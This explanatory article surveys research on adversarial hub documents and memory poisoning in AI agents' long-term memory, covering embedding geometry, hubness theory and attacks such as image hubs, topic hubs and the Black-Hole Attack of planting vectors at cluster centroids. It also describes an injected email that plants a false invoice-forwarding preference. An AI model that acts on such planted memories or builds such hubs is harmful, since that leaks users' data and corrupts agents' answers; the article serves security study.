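# Adversarial Hub Documents in the Long-Term Memory of AI Agents

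## Agent memory, nearest-neighbour retrieval and the meaning of a hub

An adversarial hub is an item that an attacker makes or chooses so that a similarity search returns it for many unrelated queries. The idea comes from research on searching large collections of images and documents. It matters for AI agents, programs in which a language model uses tools such as email or a calendar, because many agents now keep a long-term memory and search it in the same way. A planted memory that turned up in most searches could reach the agent during unrelated tasks, long after the attacker's only contact with the agent. Root's 2026 master's thesis, *Hub-based memory poisoning*, applied the idea directly to an agent's memory database.

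### How an agent stores and retrieves memories

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's short-term memory, which ends with the session, from its long-term memory, which is kept in a persistent store. The store can hold facts (a user's preferences, a company's policies), experiences (past actions and their results) and procedures (steps the agent can load and follow). *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a longer context window cannot replace this store, because the window's contents do not carry over to later sessions by themselves.

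Suppose an assistant handles email, invoices and travel for Ruth, who owns a small print shop. Its memory store holds 20 items. One records her name and business, another her preference for morning trains, and a third how the assistant last chased an unpaid invoice. When Ruth asks for something, the assistant needs the few memories relevant to her request.

It finds them through embeddings. An embedding model turns each memory into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more, in such a way that texts with similar contents lie close together. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, describe how a database of such vectors answers a query. The embedding model converts the query into a vector, an index looks for the nearest stored vectors, and the database fetches the records that belong to them. The usual measure of nearness is cosine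 similarity, the cosine of the angle between the query vector q and the memory vector m:

cos(q, m) = (q · m) / (‖q‖ ‖m‖)

The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In top-k retrieval, the system ranks the memories by this value and returns the k highest-ranked.

Plain top-k retrieval fills all k places however poor the matches are, so an item can be retrieved without being close to the query in any absolute sense. Pathak and Sharma (2026) state in *When Global Gating Is Enough* that a new item enters a query's top k exactly when its similarity to the query exceeds that of the item now in k-th place. Suppose a request about train tickets and a request about ink prices have vectors at right angles. An item halfway between them has a similarity of about 0.71 to both. With k = 3, it appears in both result lists unless three memories about trains,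 or three about ink, score higher. Real embedding spaces leave room for such items because of their high-dimensional geometry.

Retrieval is one step in a cycle. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) set the cycle out formally in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for poisoned agent memories. Before session t, the system searches the memory left by the previous session, Mₜ₋₁, with the user's request xₜ, and places the result in front of the request. The agent then works on the task, calling tools and reading what they return. After the session the system updates the store from the record of everything that happened, τₜ:

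retrieved context: cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)
new memory: Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

Here ρ stands for any search method, and U for whatever a system does when it writes to memory, such as extracting facts, merging entries or linking them. Working systems often add steps before and after the similarity search. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes filters that first select memories by recency, task or type, and a ranking stage that refines the results before they enter the prompt. Either step can exclude an item that similarity alone would have included.

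The record τₜ includes text from outside, which an attacker can exploit. In an example from Yang and colleagues, an email falsely states that the user wants outgoing invoices also sent to a certain address. If Ruth's assistant has no memory and follows the email, it leaks one invoice, but if it stores the statement as her preference, it may leak every later invoice. In their formal model, the attacker's only action is to add text to one tool result in one session.

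### Counting how often an item appears

Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, defined the k-occurrence of a point, Nₖ(x), as the number of times it appears among the k nearest neighbours of the other points in a data set. Points with very high counts are hubs, and points with very low counts are antihubs. For a retrieval system it makes more sense to count over queries. *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* (2021), a paper on searching videos with text, does this:

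Nₖ(x) = Σᵢ pᵢ,ₖ(x), where pᵢ,ₖ(x) is 1 if x is among the k nearest items to query qᵢ, and 0 otherwise.

Each query has exactly k places to fill, so the counts of all items together come to k times the number of queries. The average k-occurrence is therefore

k × (number of queries) / (number of items).

Suppose Ruth makes ten requests and the assistant retrieves three memories for each. That gives 30 places for 20 memories, an average of 1.5 each. The memory that records her name and business appears in six of the ten result lists. A note planted by an attacker appears in nine, six times the average, which makes it a hub. The other 18 memories share the remaining 15 places, so at least three of them never appear.

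The planted note still holds only one of the three places each time it is retrieved. Its retrieval success, the share of queries with at least one planted item in the top k, is 90%. Its occupancy, the average share of the top k places that planted items hold, is 9 out of 30, or 30%. A single item cannot raise occupancy above 1/k, so an attacker who wants to fill all k places needs at least k items.

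In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) used 25,000 captions to search 5,000 images, before and after adding one adversarial hub to the images. With the embedding model ImageBind, the hub reduced the share of captions for which the right image came first from 48.4% to 10.9%. The share with the right image in the top ten fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%. With the hub present, a system that shows only the first result would be close to useless, but an agent that reads all ten would usually still see the right item alongside the planted one.

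The cutoff for how far above average a hub must lie is a convention. Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026) say in *Adversarial Hubness Detector* that hubs typically appear in 20% to 50% or more of result lists, against 2% to 5% for normal documents. Those figures suit large collections, but Ruth's store has so few memories that an average one already appears in 15% of the lists.

Researchers also describe the distribution of counts by its skewness, the average of (Nₖ − μ)³ divided by σ³, where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. Skewness is zero for a symmetric distribution and grows as a few items take more of the top-k places. *HypRAG* (2026) reports such measurements for 100,000 passages of MS MARCO, a collection of web text, with 6,980 queries and k = 10. The average count is just under 0.7, so about 30% of the passages would go unretrieved even if no passage appeared twice.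 With one common type of embedding, which uses the vector of a single marker to represent the whole passage, 97.45% went unretrieved.

All these counts depend on the queries. A memory may be a hub for Ruth's requests and an ordinary item for someone who never travels or sends invoices. An attacker who cannot see the requests has to guess them or rely on the shape of the embedding space.

### What sets an adversarial hub apart

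A natural hub arises from the data without any attacker. In the caption experiment, where the average count at k = 1 was five, the strongest natural hub came first for 102 captions and the adversarial hub for 21,136. The gap is sometimes much smaller, and Zhang and colleagues found a ratio of only 1.9 when they used bird photographs to search for other bird photographs. A high count does not prove an attack. When Pathak and Sharma set a threshold on a hub score to flag about 1% of ordinary documents, it flagged 86% of the natural hubs, because the score measures how widely the search returns a document, regardless of who put it there.

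Some memories should be retrieved often. Ruth's name and business help with letters, invoices and bookings, so if that memory is retrieved six times in ten, all six retrievals may be correct. A troublesome hub is often retrieved when it is not relevant. In the bird collection, Zhang and colleagues found that some photographs came up for as many as 100 queries, while a natural hub was relevant to 28 on average, and they subtracted to get 72 retrievals that should not have happened.

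Pathak and Sharma found that, in document collections, hub scores barely distinguished broadly useful texts, namely definitions and overviews, from random documents (0.518, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation). That result may not carry over to an agent's memory, which is small and centres on one person.

A poisoned item can also do harm without being a hub. An attacker might plant a false bank account for Ruth's paper supplier, worded to match the one question in which she asks for it. Its k-occurrence over her ten requests would be 1, below the average. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *MemPoison* that MINJA, an attack that plants records through ordinary conversation, also targets individual questions and therefore generalises poorly to questions the attacker did not foresee.

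A topic hub is retrieved for questions on one topic, a wider range than a single question but narrower than all questions. The invoice note from the false email could be one. If three of Ruth's ten requests concern invoices, the note might appear in the results for those three and no others. That would be twice the average number of appearances across all ten requests, and the maximum possible within its topic. *InjecMEM* (2026) describes an attack of this type on agent memory, in which one interaction plants an item that is retrieved for a chosen topic and leaves other queries unaffected. Zhang and colleagues built image hubs for clusters of related captions. These hubs reached the top ten for all of the targeted captions and for 18.4% of captions overall, so a topic hub can also appear for queries outside its topic.

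The memory that Wang and colleagues plant has almost the opposite geometry to a hub. It is meant to be retrieved only when a query contains a chosen trigger phrase, and they shape the phrase so that texts containing it form a tight cluster, well away from ordinary texts. Such a memory would have a k-occurrence near zero over Ruth's normal requests, so a defender who looked for unusually popular items would miss it. But the attacker has to get the phrase into a later query, whereas Ruth's everyday requests are enough to retrieve a hub.

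Prompt injection is any text that a model reads as content but follows as an instruction, whether it arrives in a web page, an email or a retrieved memory. Dash and colleagues distinguish it from memory poisoning by persistence, since an injected prompt has to be in the context on every occasion, while a poisoned memory needs only one successful write. An item is a hub because of where it lies among the embeddings, whatever its text does to the model that reads it. The note in Ruth's store would be both a hub and a prompt injection if it contained an instruction, but it might instead contain a false fact, or harmless text that merely takes up a place in the results. Root's attack uses harmless text of this kind. It picks past conversations that lie near the hubs of the memory database and relies on them to displace useful context, which makes the agent's answers worse.

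Authors use the word "universal" in two senses. A universal hub is one that the search returns for queries of every kind. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, call their attack universal because one reusable template can plant many different false memories through many different documents. One of these memories might state that the user prefers a certain brand of drink, which would matter only in conversations about shopping. The authors also reword memories to raise their average similarity to a set of likely queries, which comes close to making a topic hub.

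### The claim in five premises

The claim at issue is that an attacker can steer an agent over time, despite its defences, by planting one or a few items in its memory that it retrieves repeatedly during unrelated tasks. This attack works only if five premises hold.

1. The embedding space contains positions that are close to a great many queries.
2. An attacker can make an item that lies at such a position. For most agents this means writing a text, since the memory system computes the embedding itself.
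3. The item survives the writing of memories, which may drop or reword it, and the index search, which may examine only part of the store.
4. Its retrieval changes what the agent says or does, and the effect lasts across sessions.
5. Defences do not remove it at an acceptable cost in accuracy, delay or lost memories.

Pulipaka and colleagues count their attack as a success only when the system writes the false memory, a later search retrieves it, and the agent acts on it. The success rate for the whole attack can be much lower than the rate for a single step. GPT-5.5 stored the false memories in up to 99.8% of cases, and when a search retrieved one, agents carried out the attacker's action in 60% to 89% of evaluations, depending on the model. From start to finish, with an external program managing the memory, the attack changed conversational behaviour in 41.0% to 73.9% of evaluations. Lin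 and colleagues warn against mistaking the conditional figure for an end-to-end one.

These experiments bear on how agents write, retrieve and use memories, but the false memories were tied to particular subjects, so the experiments don't show whether anyone can make a hub. Zhang and colleagues' image experiments demonstrate hubs in a searchable collection, but they don't include an agent that writes memories or acts on them.

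Success at one link also does not guarantee that the conditions for the next are met. If Ruth's assistant rewords the planted note before storing it, the store will hold the embedding of the new wording, and the note could lose the position that made it a hub even though its message is intact.

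## Why some points are close to many queries

The first premise is that an embedding space contains positions close to a great many queries. Much of the evidence for it predates modern language models. In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović and colleagues generated sets of 10,000 random points in 3, 20 and 100 dimensions and counted how often each point was among the five nearest neighbours of the others. In three dimensions the counts varied about as much as if every point had picked its neighbours at random. In higher dimensions a few points took a growing share of the places, and the skewness of the counts rose steeply:

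| Dimensions | Skewness, uniform cube | Skewness, Gaussian cloud |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 1.54 | 2.06 |
| 100 | 5.45 | 19.21 |

In the cube, each coordinate is a random number between 0 and 1. In the Gaussian cloud, each coordinate comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Both columns use straight-line (Euclidean) distance.

*GICDM* (2026), a paper on evaluating generative models, reports that as the dimension of Gaussian data rises, a larger share of points never appear among other points' nearest neighbors, and the top 1% of points appear more often. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (Lopez Fune, 2026) found the same trend in sets of 500 points drawn from seven kinds of distribution in 2 to 10,000 dimensions.

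The points with high counts lie near the centre of the data. In the Gaussian cloud, the correlation between a point's count and its distance from the mean was −0.05 in three dimensions, −0.88 in 20 and −0.87 in 100. A short calculation by Shigeto, Suzuki and colleagues (2015), in *Ridge Regression, Hubness, and Zero-Shot Learning*, explains why a central position helps. Take queries x whose mean is zero and a stored item y. Averaged over the queries, the squared distance is

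E‖x − y‖² = E‖x‖² + ‖y‖².

The first term is the same for every item. An item nearer the centre has a smaller second term, so it is closer to the queries on average.

A central point has an advantage in any number of dimensions, but in three dimensions it hardly matters. With 10,000 points, nearly every query has some very close neighbours, which are closer than the central point. In 100 dimensions no query has a very close neighbour, because all distances are similar. According to a formula that Lopez Fune derives, the distances between points in a Gaussian cloud vary by about 7% around their mean in 100 dimensions, and by less than 3% in 768, a common length for text embeddings. When the candidates are almost tied, a small advantage on every query puts the same few points into many result lists.

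If the data have no centre, this advantage disappears. Radovanović and colleagues cite a 1985 theorem by Newman and Rinott, which implies that no hubs form on a torus, a space that wraps around at its edges so that every position is equivalent. In their own experiment, the skew also did not appear when they compared points of the Gaussian cloud by cosine similarity, because the cloud surrounds the origin evenly and no direction is more central than another.

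### Hubs in real data

Radovanović and colleagues then examined 50 real data sets. Skewness had a correlation of 0.62 with the number of dimensions and 0.80 with the intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many dimensions the data really use. To test whether intrinsic dimension was the cause, they shuffled the values of each attribute among the points, which destroys the dependencies between attributes and raises the intrinsic dimension to the full number of dimensions. Skewness rose in the great majority of the high-dimensional sets.

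The text collections among these 50 sets used word counts, but modern embeddings also have hubs. The MS MARCO test described above had fewer places in its search results than passages, so filling those places at random would have left about half of the passages unretrieved. *HypRAG* reports that 74.3% went unretrieved, with a skewness of 71.3, when each passage's embedding was the average of the vectors of all its word pieces.

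Natural hubs in a large collection also reach only a small share of queries. Pathak and Sharma measured the share of their probe queries that each of the top 1% of documents by count would reach with k = 10 in a collection of 100,000. The median was 0.11% and the 99th percentile was 0.29%. An average document reaches 0.01%, so these documents are hubs by the definition used here, but their reach is far below the 20% to 50% that Habler and colleagues give as typical.

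### Why the centre is nearly empty

Natural hubs are weak because no real item lies at the best position. In the d-dimensional Gaussian cloud described earlier, the squared distance from a point to the centre is about d, because it is the sum of d squared coordinates that average 1 each. The squared distance between two points is about 2d, because each coordinate difference has a variance of 2.

The centre has to beat the nearest of all the other points, so the scatter around these averages matters too. It grows only with the square root of d:

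| Dimensions | Squared distance to the centre | Squared distance to another point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 ± 2.4 | 6 ± 4.9 |
| 400 | 400 ± 28 | 800 ± 57 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations. In three dimensions the two ranges overlap heavily, and among thousands of points some will be much closer than the centre. In 400 dimensions a point would have to be seven standard deviations closer than usual to match the centre.

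The points also lie far from the centre, by the same arithmetic. In 400 dimensions their distance from it is about 20, with a standard deviation of only 0.7, so they form a thin shell. Almost no points lie near the centre, even though a Gaussian cloud is densest there, because that region has so little volume. Halving a ball's radius reduces its volume to one eighth in three dimensions and to 1/2⁴⁰⁰ in 400.

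Radovanović and colleagues noted that hubs are outliers in one sense, since they sit in sparsely populated regions even though they are close to many other points. Li and colleagues embedded HotpotQA, a collection of Wikipedia passages with questions about them, and found almost no passages in a wide region around the collection's centroid. When they divided the passages into clusters, the area around each cluster's centroid was nearly empty as well. Natural hubs are therefore just the items on the inner side of a shell around the centre, and a vector planted at the centre itself would have a much larger advantage than any of them.

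### A theorem about the centroid

Li and colleagues turned this comparison into a theorem. Suppose a store holds n items, drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution that may be wider in some directions than in others. Three numbers describe its shape. The total variance over all directions is m₁, the sum of the squared variances along its main axes is m₂, and the variance along the widest axis is L. Choose an acceptable failure probability δ, and let t₁ = ln(2/δ) and t₂ = ln(2(n − 1)/δ). If

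2(m₁ − 2√(m₂t₂)) > (1 − 1/n)(m₁ + 2√(m₂t₁) + 2Lt₁),

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, a given item is closer to the centroid than to any other item in the store.

The proof compares two bounds, each of which fails with probability at most δ/2. The right-hand side is an upper bound on the item's squared distance to the centroid. The left-hand side is a lower bound on its squared distances to all the other items at once. This lower bound decreases as n grows, because with more items it is more likely that one of them is unusually near. If the left-hand side is larger than the right-hand side, the centroid is nearest to the item with probability at least 1 − δ.

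For evenly spread data with a variance of 1 in each direction, m₁ and m₂ both equal d, and L is 1. Take 100,000 items and δ = 5%. Then t₁ is about 3.69 and t₂ about 15.20, and the condition becomes, nearly enough,

d − 19.4√d − 7.4 > 0.

The smallest number of dimensions that satisfies the condition is 393. Many text embeddings have 768 or more, which is more than enough if the embeddings are evenly spread.

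The required number of dimensions grows slowly with the size of the store, because n enters only through a logarithm. The same calculation gives 572 dimensions for a billion items and 190 for a store of 20 items like Ruth's. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in simulations the centroid already dominated from about 100 dimensions.

Uneven data are harder to analyse. Li and colleagues summarise the shape of the distribution with two ratios. The effective dimension, m₁²/m₂, measures how many directions carry substantial variance. The effective rank, m₁/L, is small when one direction dominates. As a rough guide, the effective dimension must exceed a value of order ln(n/δ), and the effective rank must exceed one of order ln(1/δ). These expressions omit constants that are not small. In the example, ln(n/δ) is only 14.5, but the full condition requires 393 dimensions.

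Suppose embeddings have 768 dimensions but a single direction holds half of the variance. The effective dimension is then about 4, and the condition fails badly, so the theorem no longer applies. The centroid would still be the nearest neighbor of items near the middle of the wide direction, which by a rough calculation would make up about half of a store of 100,000.

### The version for cosine similarity

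Most memory stores rank by cosine similarity, for which Li and colleagues offer a separate argument. They scale every stored vector to length 1, average the results to get a vector c̃, and take as their hub the direction in which c̃ points. If ηᵢ is the cosine between item i and the hub, then the average cosine between item i and all stored items is exactly ‖c̃‖ηᵢ. The hub's lead over an average item is therefore

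Δᵢ = (1 − ‖c̃‖)ηᵢ.

The average of ηᵢ over the store is ‖c̃‖, so the average lead is ‖c̃‖(1 − ‖c̃‖), which is at most 0.25. The measured value on HotpotQA was 0.23 for one embedding model (BGE) and 0.24 for two others (Contriever and GTE). If the vectors have no common direction, ‖c̃‖ and the lead are both close to zero, which matches the absence of hubs in the Gaussian cloud under cosine similarity.

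The argument so far is exact, but the hub has to beat the best item, not just the average one. The authors assume that the cosines between item i and the other items thin out above their average as a bell curve does. The chance that any given item beats the hub is then at most about exp(−Δᵢ²/2σᵢ²), where σᵢ is the standard deviation of those cosines. Multiplying this by the number of items gives an approximate upper bound on the expected number that beat the hub.

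The assumption is weakest for the highest cosines, which decide which item comes first, because texts on the same subject produce a few cosines far above the average. The result also sets a strict condition. Taken at face value, with a lead of 0.24, 100,000 items and 5% allowances for exceptions and for failure, it requires the cosines to have a standard deviation of no more than 0.04. For vectors spread perfectly evenly in 768 dimensions, the standard deviation is already 0.036, which leaves little room for the unevenness of real text. The paper presents this result as a claim and tests it on data.

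### Measurements on real and simulated embeddings

Li and colleagues embedded HotpotQA passages with three versions of BGE (384, 768 and 1,024 dimensions) and built stores of between 100 and 100,000 items. They then measured how often a vector was closer to the centroid than to any stored item, both for the stored passages and for separate queries.

With one centroid for the whole store, the share was high in small stores and fell as the stores grew. For evenly spread data, the theorem guarantees a share of at least 95% with 100,000 items in 768 dimensions. Real embeddings evidently differ from a single even cloud enough to lower the share.

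When each store was divided into clusters of about 100 items, each with its own centroid, the share stayed above 84% for Euclidean distance and above 74% for cosine similarity, whatever the size of the store. Queries followed a similar pattern to stored passages, so the pull extends beyond the items used to compute the centroid.

Simulations with Gaussian data separate the two causes. In 10 dimensions, the centroid almost never ranked first for a query. From 100 dimensions upwards it usually did, and at 1,000 dimensions the share of queries for which it ranked first reached 100%. When all the points came from one cloud, this share fell as the number of points grew. When they came from many clouds of 100 points each, it settled at 60% to 70% as the total grew.

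These results support the premise in a narrower form than the word "universal" suggests. A cluster centroid competes with only about 100 items, so it continues to attract the queries near it, but only those queries. A store of 100,000 items has about 1,000 such clusters. Covering most queries in a large store would therefore take many planted vectors, and the attack built on the theorem does use many. A single vector has its best chance in a small store. An agent's memory may well be small, and Ruth's store, with 20 items, would be smaller than any store tested.

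### Low dimensions and many topics

In very low dimensions, geometry rules out strong hubs. Radovanović and colleagues point out that one point can be the nearest neighbour of at most 2 others on a line, 5 in a plane and 11 in three-dimensional space, though this limit grows exponentially as dimensions are added. Older vector collections, with 96 to 128 dimensions, fall between these cases and modern text embeddings. When Li and colleagues planted vectors at cluster centroids in three such collections, the planted vectors took 11% to 26% of the top ten places, compared with 60% to 80% in similarly sized collections of text embeddings. Dimension may not fully explain this difference, because the older vectors were produced by older methods and their distribution differs in other ways.

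A defender cannot easily reduce hubness by shortening the embeddings. When Radovanović and colleagues compressed real data sets with principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions of greatest variance, skewness hardly changed until only a small percentage of the dimensions remained. By that point the compression was reducing the intrinsic dimension and could lose information that the search needs.

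A store that covers many topics has many local centres, and natural hubs gather around them. In most of the 50 real data sets, a point's count was more strongly related to its distance from the nearest cluster mean than from the overall mean. *Localized Centering* (Hara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2015) used artificial documents to separate the effects of dimension and store size. With 2,000 documents in 4,000 dimensions, the correlation between a document's count and its similarity to the overall centroid was 0.76. With 10,000 documents in 500 dimensions, that correlation was only 0.18, but the correlation with similarity to the centroid of the document's 20 nearest neighbours was 0.77.

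In four real text collections, Hara and colleagues found that hubness, measured by skewness, kept rising as they increased the sample from 100 to 4,000 documents. Their vectors were weighted word counts, so the exact figures may not carry over to learned embeddings. But the pattern fits the later measurements on BGE, in which a growing store weakened the overall centroid and left the local ones strong.

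Real topics also overlap. Li and colleagues found that their clusters had a silhouette score of about 0.06 on three collections, where 1 means clearly separate clusters and 0 means heavily overlapping ones. The centroids still attracted many queries, because each lies in the middle of its own items even if a neighbouring cluster overlaps with them. Density was a greater obstacle than overlap. When a query had many closely matching documents, they competed with the planted vector and it took fewer places in the results, although its share remained substantial even in the densest regions.

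### Anisotropy

Anisotropy has two meanings in the literature, and the two properties affect hubs differently. In the theorem, it means that a few directions hold most of the variance. This makes hubs at the centroid less certain, because items can lie close together along the remaining directions. More often, it means that the embeddings are all shifted from the origin in the same direction, which helps create hubs under cosine similarity. The shift does not affect Euclidean distance, because moving every point by the same vector leaves the distances between them unchanged.

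Lopez Fune shows that random vectors whose coordinates are all positive have a clearly positive average cosine in any number of dimensions, even though they are unrelated, because they all lean in the same direction. If the vectors are centred so that each coordinate has a mean of zero, the average cosine goes to zero and the cosines' spread shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. Several defences are based on this kind of centring.

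Text embeddings, including those of queries, tend to point in a shared direction. Pathak and Sharma compared the centroid of each topic's queries with the centroid of all queries, using five embedding models. The average cosine similarity ranged from 0.47 to 0.96 and was high for four of the five. They also searched for a vector that would reach many queries on one topic and few on others, and did not find one. Moving a vector towards one topic's queries therefore tends to move it towards the rest as well. The search still may not return it for all of them, because the stored items share the same direction and the vector has to outscore those written about each topic.

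### When queries and stored items lie apart

Much of the theory treats queries and stored items as samples from the same distribution. In practice a query may be a short question and a stored item a paragraph. The calculation by Shigeto and colleagues extends easily to this case. If the queries have mean μ, then

E‖x − y‖² = E‖x − μ‖² + ‖y − μ‖²,

and the best position is the centroid of the queries, wherever the stored items happen to be.

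Shigeto and colleagues also show that the spread of the stored items affects how strong hubs are. Suppose the queries have a variance of 1 per coordinate in 100 dimensions, and two items have squared distances from the centre that differ by two standard deviations. If the items also have a variance of 1, the more central item's average squared distance to the queries is smaller by 28, which is 14% of the average squared distance between queries and items. If the items have a variance of 4, the difference is 113, or 23%. Hubs are therefore stronger when the queries lie close together and the stored items are widely scattered.

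A gap between queries and documents can worsen the problem. Li and colleagues observed that queries from different collections lie in similar regions, away from the documents, presumably because most queries are questions or short phrases. An item placed among the queries therefore has few other documents near it. The success of vectors built from public queries alone was limited on only four of 14 collections, and in all four the queries and documents nearly coincided.

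Ruth's assistant receives instructions, such as a request to book a train, but it stores statements about her habits and past tasks. The embeddings of her requests may therefore also lie apart from those of its memories. If they do, the position most exposed to attack is the center of Ruth's usual requests, and an outsider might estimate that center from other people's requests without seeing the store.

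## Making a vector that many queries retrieve

The second premise is that an attacker can make an item that lies close to a great many queries. The simplest cases are attackers who do not have to write text. Some can store any vector they like. Others have to submit an image or a sound recording, but they can alter it in tiny steps and so move its embedding almost continuously. An attacker who writes text has less freedom, because the smallest possible change is one character or word.

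### Moving an image towards the centre of the queries

Zhang and colleagues, whose caption experiment appeared earlier, start with an ordinary image g and a sample of queries with embeddings q₁, …, qₘ. They look for a small change δ to the image that makes its average similarity to the sample as high as possible:

maximise (1/m) Σᵢ cos(E(g + δ), qᵢ), where no pixel value changes by more than ε.

E is the embedding model. The attacker has a copy of it, so a program can calculate how each pixel affects the average and adjust all the pixels in small steps. In the main tests, ε is 16 brightness levels out of 255, a common limit for changes that people are unlikely to notice.

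The average simplifies as in the previous section's cosine argument. For any embedding e, it equals ‖q̄‖ cos(e, q̄), where q̄ is the mean of the sampled queries after scaling each to length 1. Since ‖q̄‖ does not depend on the image, the attacker only has to point the image's embedding in the direction of q̄ and does not have to match any single query.

The hub described earlier, which ranked first for more than 21,000 of the 25,000 test captions, was made using a sample of only 100 captions. Zhang and colleagues repeated the procedure 100 times with the ImageBind model, and on average the hub ranked first for 85.1% of captions and in the top ten for 99.0%. On three other models, the first-place rate ranged from 62.0% to 97.6%. When captions were used to search a collection of sounds, an altered recording ranked first for 52% to 58% of them and in the top ten for 81% to 86%. Halving the permitted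 change to the image lowered the first-place rate on ImageBind to 62.8%, and quadrupling the permitted change raised the rate only to 91.5%.

A sample of 100 is enough because an average settles down quickly. If the queries have a total variance of m₁ around their true centre, the mean of m sampled queries misses that centre by an expected squared distance of m₁/m. A vector placed at the estimated centre is then at an average squared distance of

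m₁(1 + 1/m)

from a new query. With m = 100 that is only 1% more than the minimum. In the experiments, too, larger samples brought little further gain.

The attack also depends on the empty region around the centre. When Zhang and colleagues aimed the image at the most central sampled query instead of the average of the queries, the image ranked first for only 11.8% of captions.

### The gap between images and text

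In ImageBind, an image and its correct caption have an average cosine similarity of 0.311. The centroid of the captions has an average similarity of 0.454 to the individual captions. The hub, an altered image, reached 0.392, so it was closer to a typical caption than the correct image usually is.

It could get that close because images and captions occupy separate regions of the space. The average similarity is 0.219 between two captions and 0.292 between two images, but only 0.014 between an image and a caption that does not belong to it. Ordinary images are all far from the captions, so an image moved most of the way across the gap outranks nearly all other images.

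Searches within one kind of data have no such gap. When bird photographs were used to search for other bird photographs, the hub came first for only 4% to 20% of queries, depending on the model, but it reached the top ten for 67% to 91%. An agent that reads ten results would therefore receive the planted image in most searches. This experiment also resembles an agent's memory more closely, because requests and memories are usually both text.

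Newer models may have closed part of the gap. Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025), in *One Pic is All it Takes*, attacked a system that answers text questions by searching screenshots of about 1,000 document pages. They altered one image to try to make the search return it for every question and make the model reading it refuse to answer. With CLIP, a widely used older embedding model, the image came first for 90% to 98% of the test questions. With two newer models, ColPali and GME, it never came first, and it reached the top five for only about 5% of questions with ColPali and 13% to 19% with GME. Shereen and colleagues explain the difference using plots of the embeddings, which show questions and pages in separate regions for CLIP and close together for the newer models.

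Other differences may have contributed. Their limit on pixel changes was half that of Zhang and colleagues, and a single image had to control both the search and the answer. ColPali also represents a page by many vectors instead of one, so there is no single centroid to aim at. But when the image had to match only one question, it came first in 40% to 80% of runs with ColPali and GME, so the method was not simply too weak for these models. CLIP was also the worst of the three at finding the correct page, which is a good reason not to use it for document search even without an attacker. It ranked a correct page first for only 21% of questions, against 58% for GME and 67% for ColPali.

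### Hubs for one topic

A topic hub uses the same calculation with a narrower sample of queries. In one test, Zhang and colleagues used all the captions containing a given word, such as the name of an object. The hub came first for 28.6% of those captions, reached the top ten for 61.7%, and almost never appeared for other captions. In another test, they divided the 25,000 captions by meaning into 1,000 clusters of about 25 each. A hub aimed at one cluster came first for every caption in it.

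The difference probably reflects how tightly each group of captions lies around its centre. Captions that share the word "table" can describe scenes as different as a restaurant and a game of ping-pong, whereas captions in one cluster describe similar scenes. The cluster hubs had wider side effects, ranking first for 8.6% of all captions.

Attacks on narrower targets sometimes worked even on the models that had resisted a universal hub. Shereen and colleagues aimed an image at groups of five related questions. With ColPali and GME, the image ranked first for 12% to 24% of the questions and in the top five for 56% to 72%. Closing the gap between questions and pages may therefore protect a system from a single image that is retrieved for every question, but not from images aimed at individual topics.

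### Unknown models and unfamiliar queries

So far the attacker has had a copy of the embedding model. To relax that assumption, Zhang and colleagues built hubs with three models and tested them on a fourth. The results fell into two groups:

| Target model | Hub ranked first | Hub in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 76.9% | 98.2% |
| OpenCLIP-ViT | 76.2% | 98.1% |
| AudioCLIP | 0.2% | 1.1% |
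| OpenCLIP-RN50 | 0.1% | 0.7% |

ImageBind contains the image component of OpenCLIP-ViT, so an attacker targeting either model had a closely related one to work with. For the other two targets, the altered image moved towards the centre of the captions, but not far enough to outrank the genuine images.

An attacker who can submit images to the target's embedding model and read the results can instead improve the image by trial and error. After 100,000 submissions, the hub reached the top ten for 15% to 23% of captions. The method worked to some degree on all four models, including the two on which the transferred hubs had failed.

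The universal image for document pages transferred even less well. Shereen and colleagues found that it never reached the top five when the attacker had prepared it only with models other than the target model. Preparing it for several models at once, including the target, helped only a little. The image then reached the top five for 33% of questions with CLIP and for 4% or fewer with ColPali and GME.

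These results show that the attack depends most on knowing which model the system uses. Zhang and colleagues reply that many real systems use one of a few popular image and sound encoders, which an attacker could guess. This is reasonable for systems built on public models, but the guess has to be close, because similar performance on ordinary searches was not enough for a hub made with one model to work on another.

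Not knowing the queries is a smaller obstacle. Hubs built from the captions of a video collection, and tested on the original image captions, ranked first for 35.8% of them and in the top ten for 76.8%. Hubs built from sound captions reached the top ten for 41.9%, and those built from bird descriptions did so for 23.0%. Substitute queries worked better the closer they were to ordinary descriptions of scenes.

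Topic hubs were less affected by this change. When both sets of captions covered the same topic, a hub built from the substitute captions was the top result for 72% to 97% of the real captions on that topic, depending on the collection. If this result carries over to text, an attacker could target requests about invoices with a hub built from other people's invoice requests.

### The Black-Hole Attack

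Li and colleagues remove the image altogether. In their Black-Hole Attack, the attacker computes a centroid from the stored vectors and inserts new vectors at almost the same position. In its simplest form, with N stored vectors vᵢ, the planted vectors are

pⱼ = c + εⱼ, where c = (1/N) Σᵢ vᵢ

and each εⱼ is a small random offset. Any text can accompany a planted vector, because the attacker sets the vector directly instead of computing it from the text. The construction uses no queries.

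A single centroid works poorly for a large store, for the reasons given in the previous section. The stronger version first divides the stored vectors into clusters with k-means, a standard method for grouping nearby points, and then plants vectors at each cluster's centroid. The number planted is proportional to the cluster's size, so with a planted share of 1%, a cluster of 1,000 vectors gets ten.

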